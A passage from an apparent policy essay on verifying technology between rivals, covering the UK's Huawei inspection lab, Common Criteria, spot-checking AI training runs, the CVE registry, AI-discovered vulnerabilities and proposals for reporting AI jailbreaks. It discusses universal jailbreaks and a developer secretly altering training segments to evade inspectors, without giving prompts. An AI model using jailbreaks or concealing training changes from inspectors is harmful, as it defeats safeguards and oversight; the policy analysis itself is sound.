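For most of the laboratory's first decade, inspectors with unusually deep access could not show that they were reading the code that ran in British networks. They could test the equipment, but this could not rule out a hidden function that their tests never triggered. Even a matching binary would have shown only that the inspectors had read the right code, not that the software was safe.

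### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

The board's 2017 report, like the two before it, concluded that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". In July 2018 the board said for the first time that it could give only "limited assurance" of this. The main reasons were that the laboratory could not trace most binaries back to their source code, and that many products contained another company's operating system, which would lose its maker's normal support in 2020, years before the products were due to be retired. That operating system kept all its programs in one shared area of memory, so an attacker who broke into one program could take over the rest.

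| Report | Verdict | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Risks sufficiently mitigated | Hard to recruit staff who could get clearance |
| 2016 | Risks sufficiently mitigated | Code improving, but below industry good practice |
| 2017 | Risks sufficiently mitigated | Incomplete source code; builds not repeatable |
| 2018 | Limited assurance | Most builds still not repeatable; operating system about to lose support |
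| 2019 | Limited assurance | No material progress and no credible plan for repairs |
| 2020 | Limited assurance | Eight builds verified; critical flaws in broadband equipment |
| 2021 | No overall improvement in quality | Good progress on individual faults |

The 2019 report is the harshest. The laboratory had found several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in that year's evaluations. It had also compared two versions of the software in Huawei's 4G base stations. The older one contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, drawn from four OpenSSL versions. Anyone repairing a flaw in OpenSSL would have had to find and fix every copy. The newer one had only six complete copies but still appeared to be vulnerable to ten published OpenSSL flaws, some known since 2006.

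Huawei's rules required programmers to copy data with "safe" functions, which check that the data fit into the space allocated. About 11 percent of the calls to one group of copying functions in the binary used unsafe versions. Some programmers had also defined a function whose name began with "SAFE" but which only called the unsafe one. A reviewer skimming the source code for safe names would have mistaken these calls for safe ones. The board thought some developers might be deliberately hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

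The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state was responsible for the defects, which were basic mistakes that any capable attacker could exploit. But the laboratory could not determine whether the vulnerabilities it found were intentional. A deliberate flaw would be easy to hide in software this untidy, because inspectors would have trouble telling it from the accidental ones.

The NCSC argued that finding so many problems showed the system was working. The NCSC could give even limited assurance only because the laboratory knew the defects in British networks so well. This seems fair, but it also means the assurance did not cover new products, which the laboratory had not yet studied.

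### Huawei's response

In 2016 Huawei rejected an HCSEC report that described many of the same problems. By July 2018 it had changed its tone, and a spokesman told ISPreview (2018) that the company was grateful for the board's feedback and committed to fixing the issues. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* says that its directors had approved a company-wide programme to improve its software engineering, with an initial budget of $2 billion. The NCSC replied in effect that Huawei had set a budget but had no plan.

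Huawei did make repairs when Britain told it exactly what to fix. Together with the operators, it had updated or replaced 17 percent of the circuit boards running the old operating system by the end of 2019, and it dealt with another 35 percent in 2020, according to the board's *Annual Report 2021*. But in 2019, while fixing critical flaws in broadband equipment, Huawei added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences.

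### What decided the ban

In January 2020, despite Huawei's poor engineering and two reports that gave only limited assurance, the government decided that the company could still supply 5G equipment if it stayed out of the "core" of the network, as Digital Trends recounts. Another condition was that the laboratory continue its work.

On 15 May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions, which cut Huawei off from American technology for making chips. On 14 July, Britain banned operators from buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, traces the decision to new NCSC advice on the sanctions. The oversight board had no input into it.

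The sanctions made the laboratory's task harder. Huawei had already begun to replace American components, and the laboratory expected to need more hardware specialists to examine the new designs. The NCSC feared that it could no longer give enough assurance about some products. Britain's official reason for the ban was partly that it could no longer verify Huawei's equipment, a problem caused by American policy rather than by anything the laboratory had found.

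Ministers were also under political pressure. *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment* (Meyer, 2020) describes the government as giving in to the United States and to many of its own members of parliament. The timing fits both the technical and the political explanation, and ministers may well have welcomed a technical reason for a decision their allies already wanted.

Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, said that the year's decisions on Huawei could delay 5G by two to three years and add up to £2 billion to its cost, The Canary reported. BT and Vodafone had warned that they would need at least five years to remove Huawei's equipment, according to ITPro. The UK government's *Legal notices issued to 35 UK operators* (2022) made the removal legally binding and kept the deadline at the end of 2027.

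Huawei's spokesman, Ed Brewster, told Telecoms Tech News (2020) that the ban was disappointing, would raise bills and could move Britain into "the digital slow lane". A Chinese official quoted by WorldECR (2020) accused Britain of politicising a commercial and technological matter. Huawei could reasonably complain that it had paid for ten years of inspections and then lost its market for a reason that better software would not have changed.

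The laboratory was on the American trade blacklist because it was part of Huawei's British company, and this sometimes delayed its purchases of testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which existed only to hold it.

Huawei accepted the inspections because it wanted to sell to British operators. A government could put similar pressure on a foreign AI company that wanted to sell in its market. It would have much less leverage over a rival's military models, because nobody is trying to sell them there.

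### The Common Criteria

In its 2019 statement, Huawei also called for higher common standards for checking security. One common standard, the Common Criteria, has been used since the 1990s to evaluate products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. It lets a company have a product evaluated once and sell it in many countries, instead of paying for an inspection in each.

Under the Common Criteria, a company writes a document stating what its product protects and against which threats. It then hires a laboratory that a national certification body has licensed. The laboratory examines the product and sends its findings to that body, which reviews them and issues a certificate. The certificate applies to one version of the product in stated settings. It doesn't cover threats that the company left out of its document.

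The standard has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs), which describe how closely the laboratory examines a product. A high level means that there is better evidence for the security features the product claims, not that it has more of them. At EAL 2 the laboratory tries attacks that need little skill, and at the top levels it assumes a highly capable attacker.

Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement agree to accept each other's certificates only at the lower levels. The general limit is EAL 2, plus the maker's procedures for repairing flaws. The limit rises to EAL 4 only for types of product that have a collaborative protection profile, which is a joint set of requirements written by international experts. If a certificate claims EAL 3 or more without such a profile, other members treat it as a lower-level one, according to the Common Criteria's *Certified Products* page.

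| Level | What the laboratory examines, in outline | Do other members accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| EAL 1 | The product's behaviour and its documentation | Yes |
| EAL 2 | Also the basic design and the maker's own tests | Yes |
| EAL 3 | Also how the maker controls its development work | Only with a collaborative profile |
| EAL 4 | Also the source code of the security functions | Only with a collaborative profile |
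| EAL 5 to 7 | Increasingly formal, and finally mathematical, descriptions of the design | Only as a lower-level certificate |

The general limit is therefore below the level at which laboratories must read source code, whereas the work in Banbury began with reading source code.

Cyprus became the 36th member in August 2025, a month after Bangladesh joined, according to the Common Criteria's *News and Events* page. Both accept certificates but do not issue them. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, recognises certificates from Australia and New Zealand, Canada, France, India, Italy, Japan, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. An older list by the CCUF, a forum for people who work with the standard, adds Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ethiopia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Israel, Pakistan, Qatar and Singapore.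 China and Russia are not members.

The members of the Common Criteria arrangement are not all allies, so states can evidently accept each other's shallow checks across some political divides. But the arrangement lets a member refuse a certificate where its own laws, regulations or official obligations require it. A government can therefore keep a certified foreign product out of its most sensitive systems without leaving the arrangement.

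### Why states keep the closest evaluations at home

A laboratory that reads a product's source code and full design learns how to attack it, and the laboratory's government may be able to demand that knowledge. Huawei accepted this risk in Banbury, but it insisted on approving the building's security before the laboratory could keep all of Huawei's source code there.

The best attack methods are secret too. To judge whether a product could withstand a foreign intelligence service, evaluators need to know roughly what such a service can do. An agency that shares this knowledge with a foreign laboratory helps the laboratory defend its own systems and perhaps attack those of the agency.

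Deep evaluations are also harder for others to check. Two laboratories that run the same scripted test should get similar results, but a search for subtle flaws depends on the skill and patience of the evaluators. If a foreign laboratory reports that it found nothing, an outsider can't easily tell whether the product is good or the search was poor. Countries that trust each other more can accept each other's deeper evaluations. A separate European arrangement, SOG-IS, has allowed a smaller group of governments to recognise some certificates at higher levels.

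An agreement on AI testing would probably face the same limits. Countries could fairly easily accept each other's results from simple tests of public models. But testers would need access to weights and training records to answer the questions that matter most for arms control, such as whether a model has a hidden skill, and governments would want their own people to do that work.

### Rebuilding an AI model

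Recompiling a large program may take hours on ordinary computers. An AI model's nearest equivalent to source code is everything that went into its training: the data and their order, the training program, the random starting numbers and the machine settings. To rebuild the model, an inspector would have to train it again. If one training run costs $100 million, a laboratory that rebuilt 42 models in a year, the number of products the Banbury staff evaluated in 2019, would spend $4.2 billion on computing.

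The second model would probably not match the first exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of a sum can change its result. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, for example,

(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

Training splits its sums across thousands of chips, which may finish in a different order each time, and the small differences this causes build up over the run. Engineers can force a fixed order, which slows training somewhat, but the inspector would then need the same kind of chips and the same software to reproduce the result.

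A mismatch would therefore prove very little. Comparing fingerprints of the weights avoids this problem, but it does not show how the developer made the weights.

A cheaper method would be to repeat parts of the training. The developer would save a copy of the model at, say, 1,000 points during the run. The inspector would then pick some of the segments between them at random, repeat each one with the declared data, and see whether the result came close to the saved copy. If the developer had secretly altered 10 of the 1,000 segments, and the inspector repeated *m* of them, the chance of missing all 10 would be about

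(1 − *m*/1000)^10

An inspector who repeated 20 segments would use only 2 percent of the computing needed for the original run, but would miss the cheating about 82 percent of the time. To bring that down to 5 percent, the inspector would have to repeat about 260 segments, or roughly a quarter of the training. A developer could also try to keep its changes small enough to pass as rounding errors. The inspector would also need the training data, which the developer might guard as closely as the weights.

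Even an exact rebuild of an AI model would be less useful to inspectors than a rebuild of Huawei's software was in Banbury. Huawei's source code was messy, but a patient engineer could read it and find the line that called an unsafe function. Nobody can tell from reading a model's training data whether the model can break into a power company, so an inspector who had rebuilt the model exactly would still have to test it.

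## The CVE registry of software flaws and plans for a registry of AI flaws

The Banbury laboratory could tell that Huawei's base stations contained ten known OpenSSL flaws because other people had already found and published them. The main public list of such flaws is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each one a number. The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, has run the list since 1999. The US government pays for it, now through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

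### One flaw from discovery to public record

In March 2026 Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not yet announced, on open-source software. The model found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to secure their connections. When a device connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate that a trusted authority has signed. wolfSSL did not check some of these signatures strictly enough. An attacker could have forged a certificate that made a fake bank website look genuine, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

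| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 March | Anthropic logs the flaw and reports it to wolfSSL's developers, who acknowledge it the same day |
| 30 March | wolfSSL reserves the number CVE-2026-5194 |
| 8 April | wolfSSL releases a patched version, 5.9.1 |
| 9 April | The CVE record becomes public |
| 21 April | CISA assesses the flaw |
| 2 June | Anthropic publishes the technical details |

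The dates come from Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, the company's page on the flaw, and from the official record, MITRE's *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026). The developers took 13 days to release the patch. Anthropic then withheld the details for another 55 days so that users could install the patch. The industry custom is to wait around 45 days after a patch, or 90 days after discovery if no patch appears.

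Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers. Many are software makers, such as wolfSSL, that number the flaws in their own products. wolfSSL chose the flaw's number, wrote the description and rated the severity. This arrangement is faster than sending everything through a central office, but it lets makers describe their own mistakes. wolfSSL wrote that the flaw "could lead to reduced security" if the attacker knew the signing authority's public key. Such keys are public by design, so attackers would nearly always know them. Anthropic's report on the same flaw is titled "Universal ECDSA certificate forgery for arbitrary hosts". The release notes, which Openwall (2026) reproduces, list several other signature methods as affected, whereas the CVE record mentions only one.

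wolfSSL did not play down the severity, however. It rated the flaw critical.

### How the severity score works

The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. An assessor rates how easy the attack is and how much harm it does, and a standard method converts these ratings into a number. wolfSSL judged that an attacker could attack the software over a network, without special conditions or any action by the victim, but would first need a low level of access. It rated harm to confidentiality and integrity (keeping data secret and unaltered) as high and harm to availability (keeping the system running) as low. These ratings, together with those for harm to connected systems, gave a score of 9.3 under CVSS version 4.0.

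INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), the Spanish cybersecurity agency's entry for the flaw, also gives a score of 9.1 under the older version 3. The older arithmetic is simpler. For an attack that works over a network (0.85), is easy to carry out (0.77), needs no account (0.85) and needs no help from a user (0.85),

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

If the harm to confidentiality and integrity is high (0.56 each) and there is no harm to availability (0),

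impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0)) ≈ 5.18

The sum, rounded up to one decimal place, gives a score of 9.1. If the scorer decides that the attacker needs an ordinary account, one of the 0.85s becomes 0.62 and the score falls to 8.1. Flaws count as critical from 9.0 upwards, so a single debatable judgement can move a flaw out of that class. wolfSSL assumed that the attacker needed some access, but version 4.0 of the scoring system combines the ratings differently, and the score stayed above 9.

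CVSS measures how severe an attack would be, not how likely it is. CISA's assessment of the wolfSSL flaw adds some information about likelihood. CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw and judged that attackers could not easily automate one, though a successful attack would have total technical impact. The absence of known attacks is weak evidence that intelligence agencies have not used the flaw, because they try to avoid detection.

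### The National Vulnerability Database

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, republishes every CVE record. Until April 2026, its staff tried to add details such as their own severity score and a list of affected products to every record. Security teams use these lists to search their networks for vulnerable software.

NIST's staff could not keep up with submissions, which rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (NIST, 2026). In 2025 the staff added details to almost 42,000 records, 45 percent more than in any previous year, but did not clear the backlog that had built up since early 2024. On 15 April 2026 NIST began to prioritise the most important records, such as those for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. It also stopped routinely scoring flaws that the numbering authority had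 already scored, so for many flaws the only official score will now be the one that the maker gave its own product.

Users also can't assume that every record describes a real flaw. The software company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*). The fake records had still reached the US government's official database, and one had a severity score of 10 out of 10. A hostile state could submit fake flaws to waste defenders' time or make the registry look unreliable.

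### Dependence on one government

In April 2025 the CVE programme nearly lost its funding. MITRE's $57.8 million contract with CISA was due to expire on 16 April, according to The Record. On 15 April, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the CVE board that a break in service would harm national databases, security tools, responses to attacks and "all manner of critical infrastructure", CyberScoop reported. CISA extended the contract that night for 11 months.

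The next day a non-profit group, the CVE Foundation, announced its launch. It aimed to secure the programme's "long-term viability, stability, and independence", according to Government Technology. The EU launched its own vulnerability database through its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and some private firms reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply stopped, according to a summary by daily.dev.

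The immediate danger has passed because CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract. The programme now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). But even members of the CVE board have not seen the new terms, and the money still comes from one government.

The European databases could not have replaced CVE quickly. GCVE (2026), a European system in which several organisations can issue numbers independently, lists the wolfSSL flaw as GCVE-0-2026-5194, but the entry reproduces the text wolfSSL wrote for the American programme. INCIBE's entry uses the same English text, with a note in Spanish that a translation is pending. If CVE had closed, both would have kept their old records but lost their main source of new ones until software makers started reporting to them directly. If rival states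 relied on a registry, it would be safer for makers to report to several registries from the start.

### What Mythos Preview did to the workload

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because of its hacking skills. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method for finding flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check its suspicions, and wrote a report. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then filtered out false or trivial reports.

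They ran this about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000. The model found several dozen flaws, including a 27-year-old one that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. Human experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports on various programs and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases. The sample is small, and Anthropic hired the experts, but most of the findings were clearly real.

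Anthropic shared the model with selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The launch partners named in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) were all based in the United States and included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organisations had access at first, and Anthropic added roughly 150 in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two browser versions earlier.

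The programme gave defenders a head start. It also left one American company, Anthropic, holding details of unpatched flaws in every major operating system and web browser, software that other countries also use. A rival government would have had to take Anthropic's word that only defenders saw these details.

Anthropic also searched open-source projects itself. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of what became of the findings, most recently updated on 2 November:

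| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

(Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside review, so some may be false alarms.)

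Only about 12 percent of the reported flaws had a patch. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. They had little time to deal with the latest reports, but there were also too few people to review and patch the flaws. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and as early as May some had asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to design patches. Even the outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates by November.

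The findings had received only 230 CVE numbers, along with 503 advisories from GitHub, which has its own numbering system. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory. Anyone who used the CVE list to count the flaws AI was finding would therefore get far too low a figure.

The list is still growing very fast. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports more than 67,000 new entries for 2026 by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 for the full year. By mid-November the count had already passed 100,000, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). In response, CISA plans to improve the programme's governance, widen participation, modernise its data systems and make its records more accurate. These changes should make the list more useful, but they won't give maintainers more time.

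### Keeping a flaw secret until the repair

Coordinated disclosure depends on keeping a flaw secret until a patch exists. If details get out earlier, attackers can start work at once and users have no fix to install. Some researchers publish early on purpose. In 2026, one released details of six Microsoft vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, treat this as a warning of what researchers may do when a company threatens them or breaks its promises.

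A patch also gives attackers information about the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn flaws that were public but not yet widely patched into working attacks. Once attackers have such models, the 55 days that Anthropic allowed wolfSSL's users will offer less protection, because attackers can learn much of what they need from the patch on the first day.

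Anthropic can prove that it knew about a flaw without revealing it, because it publishes a hash of each finding in a ledger, which had 7,349 entries in November. Once the details come out, anyone can check them against the hash. A state could likewise publish the hash of a report when it told a rival about a flaw, and later prove what it had disclosed.

The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the hash appeared online, so an outsider who wants to be sure of a date needs to have saved a copy. Outsiders also cannot yet check the entry for the wolfSSL flaw. Anthropic has published its report on that flaw but not the exact text behind the hash, because the text refers to other flaws that are still secret.

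### Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 required the Treasury Secretary to form a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity within 30 days. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, CISA and the NSA. According to the Federal Register (2026), the clearinghouse should coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities so that organisations don't duplicate work, confirm the flaws found, and decide which to repair first. Participation by AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure is voluntary.

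The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July and said it had already begun to take in reports and rank them by urgency. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them.

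In August, experts said the government's promises about Gold Eagle were overblown, although they thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). Gold Eagle received reports through VINCE, an existing system at CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University centre that has coordinated vulnerability disclosure since 1988. By September the Treasury was managing Gold Eagle with CISA and other agencies, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

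Some companies may have good reason to stay out. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank that reports vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. A state that reported flaws in its own power grid to an international registry would take a bigger risk, because the readers would include the countries it feared.

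Gold Eagle is also less suitable than CVE as a model for cooperation between rivals. CVE publishes its records, while Gold Eagle collects flaws that may not have patches yet. The NSA helped to set up Gold Eagle, which may make foreign governments wary of it.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

A jailbreak of an AI model is harder to describe and grade than a mistake in code. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government used export controls to cut off access to it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the government did so because of an alleged jailbreak that unlocked a narrow range of hacking help. The government later revoked the controls, which also covered Mythos.

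No accepted scale existed for the severity of a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, is far more dangerous than a trick that works on one kind of hacking request, but officials and the company had no agreed way to express the difference. Afterwards Anthropic published a Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and its Glasswing partners. It also opened a channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5. The channel pays no reward, and anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other developers about the same jailbreak and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

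Companies that build or sell AI models helped write the framework that would grade those models. They have an interest in low grades, as wolfSSL would in a low CVSS score. A foreign government would have little reason to trust the grades unless an outside body assigned them.

Two CSET analysts argued in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that the controls could only be temporary because other companies would soon catch up. They cited early research suggesting that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 might already match the latest American models at hacking. CAISI's tests in July showed GLM-5.2 to be further behind than this research had suggested, but Kimi K3.1 Pro soon confirmed that other companies were catching up.

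### Proposals for a registry of AI flaws

These plans draw partly on a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, for "coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities". Developers and outside researchers would report dangerous abilities, such as skill at finding zero-days, to a central coordinator, which would warn the agencies that could prepare defences. The scheme differs from a flaw registry because a model with a dangerous ability may be working exactly as its developer intended.

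A year later, 34 authors from AI, law and software security proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, which Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A report would identify the system, give the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policy it violates, and include tags that help the recipient decide how urgent it is. For harmful outputs, it would also state how often they appear. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass the report to everyone who might need to act, including developers, companies that host models, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. Under the proposal, developers would also promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, because terms of service often forbid the probing that finds flaws.

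In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would accept reports year-round, grade them on one public scale, notify every affected developer and relevant government at the same time, and set a deadline for repairs. It would then help the finder publish, pay them a bounty funded by the developers, and release statistics on how quickly each developer fixed its models.

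Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the present arrangements as close to useless for many researchers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a definite way to report jailbreaks, and their programmes for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons forbid participants to publish their findings without consent, even after a fix. In October 2025, for example, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Both men have a stake in the matter, as Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. However, their account of the reporting rules is easy to check.

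Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work by people from several fields. It relies instead on feedback buttons and forms inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right about how long a full repair takes, a feedback button is a poor way to deliver a detailed report, because it is attached to a single answer and has no space to explain the method that produced it.

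Developers may also fear that reports will be used against them in court. If a model later causes harm, a record that the developer knew about the flaw could help victims prove negligence. The bank lawyer saw the same problem in Gold Eagle. A voluntary registry would attract more reports if the law protected those who used it, but too much protection would let developers ignore the reports they received.

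In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and several other American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. The project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

### How AI flaws differ from software flaws

The wolfSSL flaw worked every time the conditions were right. A jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, which is why Longpre and Appel want reports to include a success rate. It also makes "repaired" hard to define. Suppose that a jailbreak works 40 times in 100, and after a fix it works twice. The developer has removed 95 percent of the problem. But if attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 times will still succeed at least once with probability

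1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 0.64

A registry would have to record the rate before and after the repair, along with the number of attempts and the settings, not just mark the flaw as closed.

The same jailbreak may also work on models from several companies. wolfSSL's developers could repair their library without consulting anyone else, but if a jailbreak affects five companies' models, the first company to publish a fix may expose the other four. The registry would have to warn all five, and a longer list of recipients makes a leak more likely. If one of the models is open-weight, the copies already downloaded will stay unrepaired.

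When wolfSSL's developers added the missing checks, they closed that route to forgery for everyone who installed the patch. But an AI developer may stop one wording of an attack and leave others open. For example, a filter that catches a jailbreak in English might miss a translation of it. Testers therefore have to try variations, and two teams that try different ones may disagree about whether the flaw is fixed.

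An entry in a registry of AI flaws is also more dangerous than a CVE entry. Defenders could learn from the public CVE record which versions of wolfSSL to replace, but an attacker would still have needed considerable skill to build an attack from it. The text of a jailbreak may be the whole attack, ready to paste into a chat window. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret and let researchers describe their work in general terms. That is sensible for public entries, but a government can't repeat a test from a general description. An international registry would need a confidential section, and its members would have to trust each other not to use what they read there.

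### What a registry could verify between states

A registry could be most useful for verifying repairs to reported flaws. If the software is open-source, a rival state would barely have to trust anyone. Its engineers could, for example, read wolfSSL's patch, confirm that the attack works on an old version, and then run it on version 5.9.1 to check that it fails.

That check covers only the software on offer, and Anthropic points out that the release of a patch doesn't mean users have installed it. A rival could scan internet-facing systems for signs of old versions, but it couldn't inspect a power company's control network without access.

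The rival could try a reported jailbreak on a closed AI model as an ordinary customer. The developer might have blocked only the exact wording in the report, so the rival would have to write its own variations and keep them secret. Only a successful attempt would be conclusive, and the rival would have to repeat the check whenever the developer changed the model.

A registry can't show that a state has reported every flaw it knows about. A government that keeps a flaw secret for its spies doesn't request a CVE number, so the registry looks the same as if the government didn't know about the flaw. If a researcher later finds and reports the flaw, the record will give the date of that report, but not who had been using the flaw before then.

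## Governments that keep or use vulnerability reports: China and the United States

China and the United States both have written rules on how officials handle flaws that the public doesn't know about. China requires companies to report such flaws to a ministry within two days. The United States has no such requirement, but when its own agencies learn of a flaw, a board of officials decides whether to tell the maker or keep it secret for use in spying and military operations. A shared registry would have to work with both governments as members.

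### China's 48-hour rule

China's internet regulator, police ministry and industry ministry published a rule on reporting vulnerabilities in July 2021, and it took effect that September. Companies doing business in China must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it, according to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The report must identify the product and version and describe the flaw's technical features and potential harm, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, still lists the reporting duty.

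Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry. They may not publish code that demonstrates an attack, or exaggerate a flaw's severity. Ordinary coordinated disclosure also asks researchers to wait for a patch, but under China's rule the government learns of each flaw before users can repair it. China's foreign ministry, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), defended the rule as a way to stop leaks and pointed out that it explicitly supports telling makers, including foreign ones.

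The industry ministry collects the reports in its National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), which is separate from the American database of the same name. The ministry must pass them to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, the national centre for responding to hacking incidents. CNCERT/CC runs another database, CNVD, whose technology partners can read the reports. One partner is the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another is Beijing Topsec, an army contractor that Cary and Del Rosso connect to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem.

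| Chinese database | Who runs it | Where its reports come from | Who else receives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVDB | Industry ministry | Companies, which must report within 48 hours | Police ministry and CNCERT/CC |
| CNVD | CNCERT/CC | Volunteers, partner databases and the NVDB | Technology partners, including an office of the Ministry of State Security |
| CNNVD | Ministry of State Security | Partner companies, which have yearly quotas | The ministry that runs it is itself an intelligence service |

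A top-tier CNNVD partner company must employ at least 20 researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimums for all 151 partners and got 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. The actual number could be higher, or lower if the ministry doesn't enforce the requirements.

Cary told The Record that the 2021 rule was like telling every American company to report its flaws to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and then telling the CIA and the NSA to partner with CISA on the database.

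### Evidence that the reports fed attacks

The most direct evidence predates the rule and concerns CNNVD. Moriuchi and Ladd (2017), in *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, examined why CNNVD, which usually published flaws faster than its American counterpart, was sometimes late. Their company, Recorded Future, concluded from statistics that the ministry was probably holding back severe flaws so that its hackers could use them. CNNVD then removed its historical data from its website. The removal looks bad, though an agency might also do this out of embarrassment.

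Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days and called the new rule a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso point out that Microsoft had less than a year of data. The groups could also have become more skilled, or Microsoft could have become better at catching them.

Cary and Del Rosso's own evidence concerns industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and power stations. CNVD published a few hundred flaws in these systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If the industry ministry had been telling manufacturers about the flaws it received, CNVD should have published them once patches came out. At least one foreign manufacturer that reported flaws in its products to the ministry said it received no reports of flaws that others had found in them. Bureaucratic confusion could explain some of this, since Cary and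 Del Rosso also found signs that the new database was undercutting the old ones.

Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council described the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, as a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for a government ministry. She based this on leaked documents from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor.

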